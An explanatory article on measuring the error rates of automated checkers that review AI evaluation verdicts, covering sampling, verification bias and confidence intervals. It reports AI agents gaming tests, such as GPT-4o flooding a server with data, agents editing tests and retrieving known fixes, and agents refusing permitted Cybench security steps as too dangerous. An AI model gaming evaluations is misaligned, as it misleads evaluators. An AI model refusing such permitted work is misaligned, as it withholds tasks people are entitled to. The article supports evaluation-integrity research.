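# Validating Automated Checks of AI Evaluation Results and Estimating Their Error Rates

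## What a verification pass does and the two errors it can make

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and records how it does. The tasks may be bugs to fix in real software, questions about a body of code, or security exercises that require finding a hidden string. Each attempt ends in a verdict, such as "solved", "failed" or "refused", and the published score is usually an average over verdicts. The verdict is issued by a grader, which is often a suite of automated tests but sometimes a person or a language model working from a marking scheme.

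Graders record some failures as successes and some successes as failures. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to disable a server by exploiting a specific software flaw. The model instead sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only the effect on the server, so it recorded a success. Under the standard in CAISI's *Background* to these cases, such a solution undermines the measurement because it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

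Wrong failures are common too. OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, choosing problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. After they repaired the tasks, agents' scores rose by up to 12 percentage points.

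Evaluators therefore increasingly run a verification pass, an automated second check that either upholds each existing verdict or flags it as wrong. The program or model that does this is called the checker. It can also make mistakes, which end up in the published score.

### One attempt, from task to score

The Coding Agent Index, a ranking run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes tasks from Terminal-Bench. An agent (a language model that can run commands and act on the results) attempts each task in a terminal, and the system logs its trajectory, which is every command it runs and every response it gets. When the agent finishes, the grader runs the task's test suite. If the tests fail, the attempt scores zero and nobody reviews it; otherwise, the trajectory goes to the checker.

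According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, that checker is Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the model Claude Sonnet 5. It gets the trajectory, the task, the tests and the reference solution, and looks for reward hacking, or earning the reward without showing the ability the task measures. Editing the test files, writing directly to the file that holds the result and downloading the answer all count as reward hacking, but reading a library's documentation does not. An agent also keeps its pass if it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself.

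The checker thus has to make fine distinctions, and its errors matter because a flagged attempt scores zero. Artificial Analysis introduced this rule in version 1.4 of the index, in August 2026, and still applied it in version 2.1, from November. It took the rule from Terminal-Bench, whose maintainers had adopted it for their leaderboard after finding agents that fetched solutions from the internet. Each agent makes three attempts at each of 66 tasks, 198 in all, so falsely flagging one legitimate success lowers the agent's Terminal-Bench score by about half a percentage point and its overall index score by a third of that. If the checker wrongly flagged one in twenty legitimate successes, an agent with 120 of them would lose six, or about three percentage points on Terminal-Bench.

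A false flag lowers an agent's score and also raises its published reward-hacking rate. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page defines this rate as the share of attempts that would otherwise pass but score zero after an integrity violation. On this benchmark, the checker reviews only passing attempts, so it can lower a score but never raise one, even when the test suite wrongly rejected a success.

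Other passes look at failures. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes scanners that find refusals and calls to unavailable tools, both of which can make an agent look less capable than it is.

### What happens after a flag

Automatic zeroing is one of several policies. Submitters to Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard can challenge a flag. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests manually finding and discarding affected attempts when violations are rare, and building an automatic failure into the scoring when they are common. AISI staff manually review transcripts for all of the institute's published capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

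A second review can clear every attempt that the first check flagged. The security company Endor Labs tested OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and its pipeline flagged seven attempts as suspicious. A second, multi-step review by language models confirmed cheating in none of them. This is a vendor's account of its own pipeline, and the second review could have missed cheating. But if the review was right, giving a zero to every attempt at the first flag would have penalized seven honest attempts.

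The policy for handling detected cheating can change an evaluation's result by more than a factor of 20. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR counted detected cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, the estimate was 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours. The interval around that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

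Misses distort the score in the other direction, because a wrong pass that the checker upholds stays in the score and appears to have been confirmed by a second check. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used cheating examples that staff had identified by hand to estimate how often the monitor missed cheating. It still presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a checker with the opposite problem. It failed to confirm genuine citations when its web searches degraded, so the fabrication rates from that period were upper bounds. Readers need to know which error dominates to tell which way to adjust a reported number.

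### Ten thousand verdicts

Suppose an evaluation has issued 10,000 verdicts, of which 200 are wrong. The prevalence, the share of all verdicts that are wrong, is 2%. A verification pass checks every verdict and flags 98% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Verdict is wrong | Verdict is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 196 correct flags | 490 false flags | 686 |
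| Checker upholds it | 4 misses | 9,310 correctly upheld | 9,314 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of correct verdicts that the pass flags, 490 of 9,800, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the pass upholds, 4 of 200, or 2%. If the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until evidence overturns it, is that the verdict is correct, then a false flag is a Type I error and a miss is a Type II error. Recall is the share of wrong verdicts that the pass flags, which is 100% minus the miss rate, or 98% (196 of 200).

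Each of these rates uses a single column of the table, but precision, the share of flags that are right, uses the top row. Precision here is 196 of 686, or 28.6%. The pass wrongly flags only one correct verdict in twenty, but more than two-thirds of its flags are false because correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1.

The same checker can increase or reduce errors, depending on how the evaluator uses its flags. Suppose the evaluator automatically reverses every flagged verdict. This fixes the 196 errors the checker caught but makes 490 correct verdicts wrong. With the 4 errors the checker missed, the number of wrong verdicts rises from 200 to 494. If people instead review the 686 flagged verdicts and judge each one correctly, only the 4 missed errors remain, and the review takes about 7% of the work of rereading everything.

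The example uses round numbers and an optimistic recall. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) compared detectors set to the same 5% false-positive rate. The paper's own small model caught 83% of reward hacks, and a language-model judge given the same information caught 71%. At those rates, the pass would miss 34 or 57 of the 200 wrong verdicts instead of 4.

One checker did better on Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a test set of Terminal-Bench 2 trajectories for scoring such judges. In detecting hacks at the level of the individual task, it made 366 correct flags and 2 false flags, missed 4 hacks, and correctly upheld 156 clean attempts. Its false-positive rate was 1.3% and its recall was 98.9%. Its precision of 99.5% would not carry over to ordinary use, because hacks made up 70% of those cases and precision falls as hacks become rarer. The prevalence of hacks varies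 widely in practice. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an auditing agent at the coding company Cursor and found that in 63% of one model's successes on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the known fix.

In the example, the number of wrong verdicts is given, but in practice someone has to establish it. A verdict's reference label is the best available judgment of whether the verdict is correct, and may come from expert review or a more thorough test. Evaluators score the pass against these labels. They can also use control cases, which are verdicts whose correctness they know in advance because they planted the error or established the answer independently.

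A checker's error rates may change over time, which is called drift. For example, if a new generation of agents wrote stranger but legitimate solutions and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 8%, the checker would wrongly flag 784 of the same 9,800 correct verdicts instead of 490. A self-auditing verification method measures and reports its own error rates as part of its normal operation. Artificial Analysis publishes the full prompt of its Terminal-Bench checker, so outsiders can inspect the criteria, but its methodology does not include a false-positive rate or miss rate for that checker.

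### Which way "positive" points

Here, "positive" means "flagged as wrong". A true positive is a wrong verdict that the pass flagged, and a false positive is a correct verdict that it flagged. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses "positive" the same way, defining the true-positive rate as the probability that a judge flags a response as incorrect when it is incorrect.

Much of the literature on model judges uses the opposite convention, in which a positive is an answer accepted as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that the judge marks a correct answer as correct, and specificity as the probability that it marks an incorrect answer as incorrect. When the pass reviews only passing attempts, flagging a verdict means rejecting the answer, so sensitivity under one convention is specificity under the other.

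| What the checker does | Positive = flagged as wrong | Positive = accepted as correct | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a correct verdict | False-positive rate | False-negative rate, or 1 − sensitivity | 5% |
| Upholds a wrong verdict | Miss rate, or false-negative rate | False-positive rate, or 1 − specificity | 2% |
| Flags a wrong verdict | Recall, or sensitivity | Specificity | 98% |
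| Upholds a correct verdict | Specificity | Recall, or sensitivity | 95% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* illustrates its method with a judge that has 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity. Used as a verification pass over successes, this judge would have a miss rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Someone who kept the judge's original labels would swap the two rates, reporting a 10% miss rate and a 30% false-positive rate.

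Renaming the outcomes does not convert precision from one convention to the other. Under the reverse convention, precision is the share of accepted verdicts that are correct, which in the example is 9,310 of 9,314, or 99.96%. The same pass has a precision of 28.6% or 99.96%, depending on which outcome the writer calls positive. To convert one figure into the other, a reader needs the underlying counts, or the prevalence and both error rates.

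Published false positive and false negative rates may describe the grader rather than the verification pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a false positive as a wrong solution that the verifier rewards and a false negative as a correct solution that it penalises. That verifier is a grader, so both errors are wrong verdicts in the terms used here, and both add to the prevalence that a pass will face. VentureBeat reported similar grader errors from an audit by the company Datacurve, in which the graders of SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve's reference labels came from a language-model judge, so both figures also reflect that judge's mistakes. If a pass checked those rejections, it would be correct to flag any working solution marked as a failure. The translation table would need adjusting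 for these cases, because flagging the verdict means accepting the answer.

### Two things called a Type I error

The 5% in the example is the chance that the checker flags a given correct verdict. Over 9,800 correct verdicts, these errors add up to 490. Statisticians also use "Type I error" for the chance that a test on a whole dataset rejects a true null hypothesis, and an evaluator may well run such a test on the verification pass itself.

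Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the false-positive rate has risen above 5%, and runs the pass on 200 verdicts known to be correct. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the pass should wrongly flag about 10 of them. The evaluator decides to raise the alarm at 16 or more false flags, which would occur by chance in about 4.4% of such samples. This 4.4% is the test's Type I error rate, the risk of wrongly concluding that the pass has got worse. It applies to each test, so repeating the test adds further chances of a false alarm. The evaluator sets this risk by choosing the threshold, but the pass's false-positive rate has to be measured, even if the checker has an adjustable cut-off. Raising the threshold from 16 to 20 would make the test more cautious without changing how many correct verdicts the checker flags.

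Feng and colleagues use both the test's Type I error rate and the judge's false-positive rate in one procedure. They test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit, and their null hypothesis is that it is not. A Type I error therefore means certifying an unreliable model, and in one illustration they hold that risk to 5%. They estimate the judge's false-positive rate from a small set of human labels and use it in the test. A judge with many false positives has the opposite effect from a Type I error, because it makes a good model look bad.

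## Choosing which verdicts to recheck and computing the error rates

To learn how often a checker errs, someone has to recheck a sample of its verdicts by a better method, and the choice of sample determines which error rates they can compute. People who recheck verdicts also make mistakes, but we treat their labels as correct for now to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

### From checker output to error rates

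*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for validating scanners, its term for automated methods that look for patterns in logs. The evaluator runs the scanner, divides the results into groups, and draws a sample from each group (stratified sampling). The evaluator then obtains reference labels for the sampled results and computes metrics by comparing those labels with the scanner's output. The guide suggests grouping results by the evaluation's outcome, the scanner's uncertainty and the category it assigned. If a scanner reports only what it detects, reviewers should also sample transcripts in which it detected nothing, to find the patterns it missed.

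For rare behaviour, the guide suggests first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags all internet use, and then picking out the cases of cheating by hand. This finds examples with little effort, but it leaves out any cheating the broad scanner missed, so a miss rate measured on those examples may be too low.

The guide's example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises. The researchers read transcripts by hand and found that agents were declining steps, calling them too dangerous. A keyword search caught a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The researchers therefore built a language-model scanner that labels each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. One researcher labelled the validation set. On 400 samples, the scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and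 chose the correct label 99.0% of the time.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false flags + misses)

F1 ignores transcripts that the scanner correctly left unflagged, so it does not give the false-positive rate. Dubois and colleagues do not publish the underlying counts, but if they computed F1 in the usual way over all 400 samples, a score that rounds to 0.998 is possible only with exactly one error and between 200 and 332 correctly detected refusals. Refusals therefore made up at least half of the sample. The guide does not say whether the error was a miss, which would make the miss rate 0.3% to 0.5%, or a false alarm, which would make the false-positive rate 0.5% to 1.5%. Dubois and colleagues also name GPT-5 as the scanner model but then credit the score to Claude Sonnet 4, which matters because error rates depend on the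 model and prompt.

After reviewing the results, the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that give up and claim the task is unsolvable, then reran the scanner on the same validation set. Such a rerun can confirm that the edit fixed a known problem, but it is a weak test of how the new version will do on new transcripts, because the validation cases prompted the edit.

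In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) developed their checker on one set of tasks and tested it on another. The checker looks for benchmark tasks whose tests require details that the task description never mentions. It flags a task only if two language models both judge that some reasonable correct solution would fail. Of 344 tasks with known answers, the researchers used 138 to develop the prompt, then froze it and scored the remaining 206 once. Recall was 81% on the development tasks and 89% on the held-out ones.

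Meridian Labs' *Validation*, the documentation for the scanning library that Dubois and colleagues used, describes a more casual routine. A developer picks good examples while browsing transcripts and records the right answer for each, and the software displays the percentage that the scanner matches. The documentation presents this percentage as a rough guide to the effect of prompt changes, and it works for that purpose. However, the percentage combines false alarms with misses, and hand-picked examples do not show how often either occurs in the full set of transcripts.

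### Rechecking only the flags

Rechecking only the flags doesn't give either error rate, even though flags are the obvious verdicts to recheck because they are few and each identifies a specific problem. In the earlier example, rechecking all 686 flags would give the precision, 28.6%, but both error rates also depend on how many of the 9,314 upheld verdicts are wrong.

The same 686 rechecked flags are compatible with very different checkers:

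| Wrong verdicts among the 9,314 upheld | Precision | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.6% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 28.6% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 28.6% | 83.6% | 5.6% |

The false-positive rate hardly changes because correct verdicts far outnumber wrong ones in every row. An evaluator with good reason to believe that wrong verdicts are rare could get a decent approximation of this rate by treating all the upheld verdicts as correct. But this assumes that verdicts nobody has rechecked are correct, and it is useless for estimating the miss rate because it sets the number of misses to zero.

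Computing both rates from whichever cases happened to get a follow-up can cause what medical researchers call partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, defines this bias as arising when patients with a positive test are more likely to receive the reference test than patients with a negative one. Leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity (recall) look too high and specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate) look too low. A checker evaluated this way would appear to miss fewer errors and raise more false alarms than it does.

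*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 hypothetical patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients; 75 of them have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. The other 400 have normal scans; 40 of them have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among the 115 biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers (91% sensitivity) and correctly identifies 35 of 60 healthy patients (58% specificity). Both figures are very inaccurate, because 75% of the patients with abnormal scans had biopsies, compared with only 10% of those with normal scans.

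### Reweighting the sample

The remedy is to apply the cancer rate among the rechecked cases in each group to the whole group. Among patients with abnormal scans, 50 cancers in 75 biopsies imply about 67 cancers in 100 patients. Among those with normal scans, 5 cancers in 40 biopsies imply 50 in 400 patients. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and its specificity was 91%. The uncorrected figures had wrongly suggested that the scan was sensitive but not very specific.

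The same calculation works for verdicts. Divide them into groups so that each group is either all flagged or all upheld. If a group contains N verdicts, and reviewers recheck n of them at random and find w wrong, then:

- Estimated wrong verdicts in the group: W = N × w ÷ n
- Estimated correct verdicts in the group: C = N − W
- Prevalence = sum of W over all groups ÷ total number of verdicts
- Miss rate = sum of W over the upheld groups ÷ sum of W over all groups
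- False-positive rate = sum of C over the flagged groups ÷ sum of C over all groups

An evaluator might use more than two groups, for example by splitting the upheld verdicts by the checker's stated confidence and sampling the low-confidence ones more heavily. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the prevalence formula to estimate the accuracy of model outputs grouped by reported confidence. The method works even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated, because it samples randomly within each group and weights the groups by size.

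People are tempted to skip random sampling within groups. If the 40 patients with normal scans were biopsied because of other symptoms, 5 in 40 overstates the rate among the other 360. Reviewers create the same problem when they pick upheld verdicts that look odd. They can still recheck the odd ones if they treat them as a separate group with its own weight.

Samples of hard cases can make a checker look much worse than it is. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer that detects unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The scorer had 68% precision and 66% recall on a sample of 550 responses weighted towards difficult cases, but 87% precision and 97% recall on a balanced sample of 288. The harder sample was good for finding failures, which is how Crayton used it, but only the balanced sample estimates how the scorer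 performs across the study's models and prompts.

A balanced sample can still hide differences between groups. In Crayton's sample, the overall false-positive rate was 11%, but it ranged from 1 in 38 for one style of prompt to 7 in 21 for another. An evaluation that compares models or prompts needs separate error rates for each one, because a scorer that produces more false positives for one model or prompt skews the comparison.

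### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The audit covered tasks rather than individual attempts, but one broken task can produce wrong verdicts for every agent that tries it. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken, based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts.

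Those 286 tasks then went through two deeper reviews. In the first, investigator agents examined each task several times, using its code to run tests and look for conventions that might settle an ambiguity. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and this review identified 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

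The filter's precision was therefore 70% by the first set of labels and 87% by the second. OpenAI also reports the two counts as 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, which treats the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. The published account describes deep review of only the flagged tasks, so under either set of labels the benchmark percentage is a minimum, and the filter's miss rate is unknown.

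A modest random check would have filled the gap. Suppose reviewers had drawn 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks at random and found 5 broken. That would imply about 22 broken tasks in the whole group, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 50. (A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of samples.) The filter's error rates would follow:

| | Agent-assisted labels | Human labels |
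|---|---|---|
| Broken among the 286 flagged | 200 | 249 |
| Estimated broken among the 445 unflagged | 22 | 22 |
| Estimated share of all 731 tasks broken | 30.4% | 37.1% |
| Filter's miss rate | 10.0% (3.5% to 20.1%) | 8.2% (2.8% to 16.8%) |
| Filter's false-positive rate | 16.9% | 8.0% |

The human campaign needed at least 1,430 reviews, five for each of 286 tasks. Another 100 tasks would have added 500 reviews, or about a third more.

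For a fixed number of reviews, a standard rule called Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total number of broken tasks. It samples each group in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of tasks in the group and p is the share that are broken. With 87% of the flagged tasks broken and 5% of the unflagged ones, this comes to 96 for the flagged group and 97 for the unflagged group. The reviewers should therefore have divided their time about equally between the groups if their only aim had been to count broken tasks. OpenAI also wanted to know which tasks were broken and why, which is a fair reason to spend more time on the flagged tasks while still reviewing some unflagged ones.

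Nobody knows p in advance, so a small pilot has to come first. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) includes a diagnostic that uses a pilot to choose which group to label next. In a pilot of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by the model Qwen, reviewers found 62 misses and 8 false positives. The diagnostic attributed 91% of the resulting bias to misses, so the next labels went to unflagged records. But small pilots can mislead. In a simulation where misses caused 12% of the bias, the estimate from a pilot of 400 was 45%, with an interval from 12% to 80%.

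Later work on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that the unflagged tasks were worth checking too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes several rounds of repairs to the benchmark. After an earlier round of revisions, two audits led by language models flagged 200 tasks, which are not the same 200 that OpenAI's reviewers judged broken. Engineers adjudicated every flag. A final review of the whole set then led to task-specific edits to 340 further tasks.

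Many of those edits changed only grading files, and an edited task had not necessarily produced wrong verdicts. Tasks whose tests required something the instructions never stated give a clearer comparison. Dan and colleagues repaired and kept 119 of these. Confirmed flags led to 25 of the repairs, and the final review led to the other 94. Most were short additions, such as an exact value or a function signature, and a capable agent might have guessed some of them. Even so, someone who looked only at the flags would have found about a fifth of these repairs.

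### Why 59.4% of 138 problems does not describe all 500

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is the source of the earlier figure of 59.4% flawed problems. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Of the audited problems, about 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

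The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, so by these labels at least 16.4% of the full benchmark is flawed. OpenAI checked the problems where flaws were most likely, since a test that rejects correct solutions can itself make a model fail. That was sensible for explaining the failures, but no reweighting can extend the result to the other 362 problems because nobody sampled them. Applying the percentage to all 500 would give 297 flawed problems, but this assumes that the problems o3 solved reliably were as likely to have bad tests as the ones it failed.

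Aggarwal and Hu ran their checker on all 500 problems and flagged 117, or 23%. As one would expect, the checker flagged hard problems more often. It flagged 85% of the problems that none of the top 30 submissions solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. Their definition of a flaw is narrower than OpenAI's, and the 23% includes false flags and leaves out flaws the checker missed, so it is not a direct estimate of prevalence either. Still, it suggests that 59.4% is far too high for the whole benchmark.

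A checker's error rates also depend on where the test cases came from. The 89% recall combines two sources: the checker caught 65 of 67 problems that annotators had excluded when OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, but only 35 of 45 flawed tasks (78%) from SWE-Bench Pro. Recall on other Pro tasks is probably closer to 78%. The 4% false-positive rate comes entirely from SWE-bench Verified, because Aggarwal and Hu found no comparable set of Pro tasks known to be sound. The checker flagged 35% of Pro, but its false-positive rate there was unknown. The test cases were also all clear ones, so neither rate covers borderline cases.

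### How many verdicts to recheck

Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size for validation as an open question. For their scanner, they chose 25% of the dataset, following an earlier project. A percentage is a poor guide because precision depends mainly on the number of rechecked cases. Their share of the total matters little unless it is large.

The textbook interval for an error rate, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), works badly for rare errors. If reviewers see no errors, it has zero width, which implies certainty. Two other intervals behave better. Wilson's interval for k errors in n cases, with p = k ÷ n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, runs between:

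[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the true rates that are compatible with the count. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more errors would turn up in 2.5% of samples, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. A spreadsheet or statistics package can compute these limits as the 2.5% point of the beta distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k). For 5 errors in 100, the exact interval is 1.6% to 11.3%, which gives the 7 to 50 broken tasks among 445. Wilson's interval is 2.2% to 11.2%, or 10 to 50 tasks. Both intervals treat the group as much larger than the sample. Since 100 is nearly a quarter of 445, allowing for the group's size would make the interval about 12% narrower.

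If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. This is because the chance of seeing no errors when the true rate is p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So 300 clean cases rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formal treatment of this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that a similar number of prompts, 299, keeps the risk of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. The 3 ÷ n bound puts all of the 5% risk on one side. A two-sided exact interval has an upper limit of about 3.7 ÷ n.

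| Verdicts rechecked | Wilson 95% interval if 5% are errors | Upper bound if none are errors (3 ÷ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% to 23.6% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 0.3% |

In these formulas, n is the number of cases in which the error could have occurred, which for a false-positive rate means only the correct verdicts. Aggarwal and Hu's 4% is 4 of 94, with a Wilson interval of 2% to 10%. The 1.3% false-positive rate on Harbor's test set, from the previous section, is 2 of 158, with an interval of 0.3% to 4.5%. The lowest and highest rates among Crayton's six groups, 1 of 38 and 7 of 21, have intervals of 0.5% to 13.5% and 17% to 55%. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant after a correction for comparing every pair, even though their intervals do not overlap. Crayton calculates that detecting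 a ten-point difference between rates of around 20% to 30% would take 292 negative cases per group.

Estimating the miss rate takes far more labels when wrong verdicts are rare. In the example of 10,000 verdicts, suppose reviewers recheck every flag and 400 of the 9,314 upheld verdicts. Only 4 of the upheld verdicts are misses, so the sample will most likely contain none, and the estimated miss rate will be 0%. The upper bound on the share of wrong verdicts in the upheld group would then be 0.75%, or about 70 verdicts. With 196 correct flags, 70 misses would mean a miss rate of 26%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, reviewers would need to recheck about 2,700 upheld verdicts and find no errors, or somewhat fewer after adjusting for the large share of the group they had sampled.

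Reweighting does not remove this difficulty and can hide it. In Cronin and Vickers's cancer example, 5 missed cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans gave a corrected sensitivity of 57%. With 2 missed cancers it would have been 77%, with 1 it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. They found the same problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which observed no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single miss would have reduced that to 70%. In their simulations of a screening study where a tenth of the patients had the reference test, nominal 95% intervals for a broader measure of accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time.

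An evaluator who cannot collect thousands of labels can split the upheld verdicts by whether they show some sign of error, then sample heavily from those that do. This helps if the sign predicts errors well. The evaluator can also plant known errors to get enough wrong verdicts, though planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

### Repeated runs of one task

These intervals assume that the rechecked cases are independent. Evaluations often run the same task many times, and a checker that misapplies a task's rules on one run is likely to make the same mistake on the others, so twenty false flags on one task are closer to one independent observation than to twenty.

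Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the error rates of classifiers. For clusters of equal size:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the within-task correlation, the share of the total variance due to differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, each run provides independent evidence. If ρ is 1, all runs of a task give the same result, so repeating them adds no information.

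Suppose reviewers recheck 1,000 verdicts from 50 tasks with 20 runs each, and the correlation ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 1,000 verdicts provide as much information as about 150 independent ones. An observed error rate of 5% then has an interval of about 2.5% to 9.8%, compared with 3.8% to 6.5% if all 1,000 were independent. If the reviewers found no errors, the upper bound would be 2% instead of 0.3%. More runs per task would barely help, because with 50 tasks and this correlation the effective sample size cannot exceed 50 ÷ 0.3, or about 167.

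A correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task is plausible for whether agents pass or fail. When Dan and colleagues ran three models with three sets of agent software on 642 tasks, differences between tasks accounted for 31.7% of the variance in results. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval across documents. An evaluator needs the correlation between the checker's errors on different runs of a task, which could be higher or lower than these correlations between agents' results, and has to estimate it from the rechecked sample.

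When clusters differ in size, or the correlation is unknown, a clustered standard error can be used without choosing a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for evaluation scores. For a checker, each rechecked case scores 1 if the checker erred and 0 if it did not. The formula subtracts the mean from every score, multiplies the results for each pair of cases from the same task, counting each pair in both orders, and adds up the products. The squared clustered standard error is the ordinary squared standard error plus that sum divided by n². Errors concentrated in a few tasks make the sum large and widen the interval. The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws, so it needs a fair number of them.

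A run on a new task adds more information than another run on the same task, so reviewers who can label only a fixed number of runs should spread them over as many tasks as possible. They should draw one run from every task before drawing a second from any. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs. With 400 runs in total, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The benchmark from the previous section loses less information to repetition because it has 66 tasks with only three attempts at each. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.3, its 198 attempts provide about as much information as 124 independent ones.

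Asking the same checker about the same verdict several times adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when one model rated the same item repeatedly on a benchmark called VerifyBench, its ratings had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

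## Deciding who is right when the pass and the reference disagree

The error rates in the previous section are only as reliable as the reference labels behind them. If the checker correctly flags a verdict and the reviewer overlooks the problem, the calculation records a false flag. The source of the labels can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's filter for broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks had a precision of 70% when measured against agent-assisted labels and 87% against reviews by five engineers per task.

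### Where reference labels come from

Dubois and colleagues recommend direct measurement or one careful annotator for objective questions, and several raters for subjective ones such as tone or harmfulness. Specialist topics often need domain experts. If the dispute is about what a piece of code does, a reviewer can run the code.

| Source of the label | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Facts a program can read, such as whether a file exists | The program may look in the wrong place |
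| One careful annotator | Clear-cut questions, such as whether an agent refused | Nobody catches the annotator's mistakes |
| Several blinded annotators | Matters of judgment, such as whether a partial answer is good enough | They may share a blind spot |
| Domain experts | Specialist claims | They are scarce, and long checks tire them |
| Running the disputed case | Whether a patch or an exploit works | It covers only the inputs someone tries |

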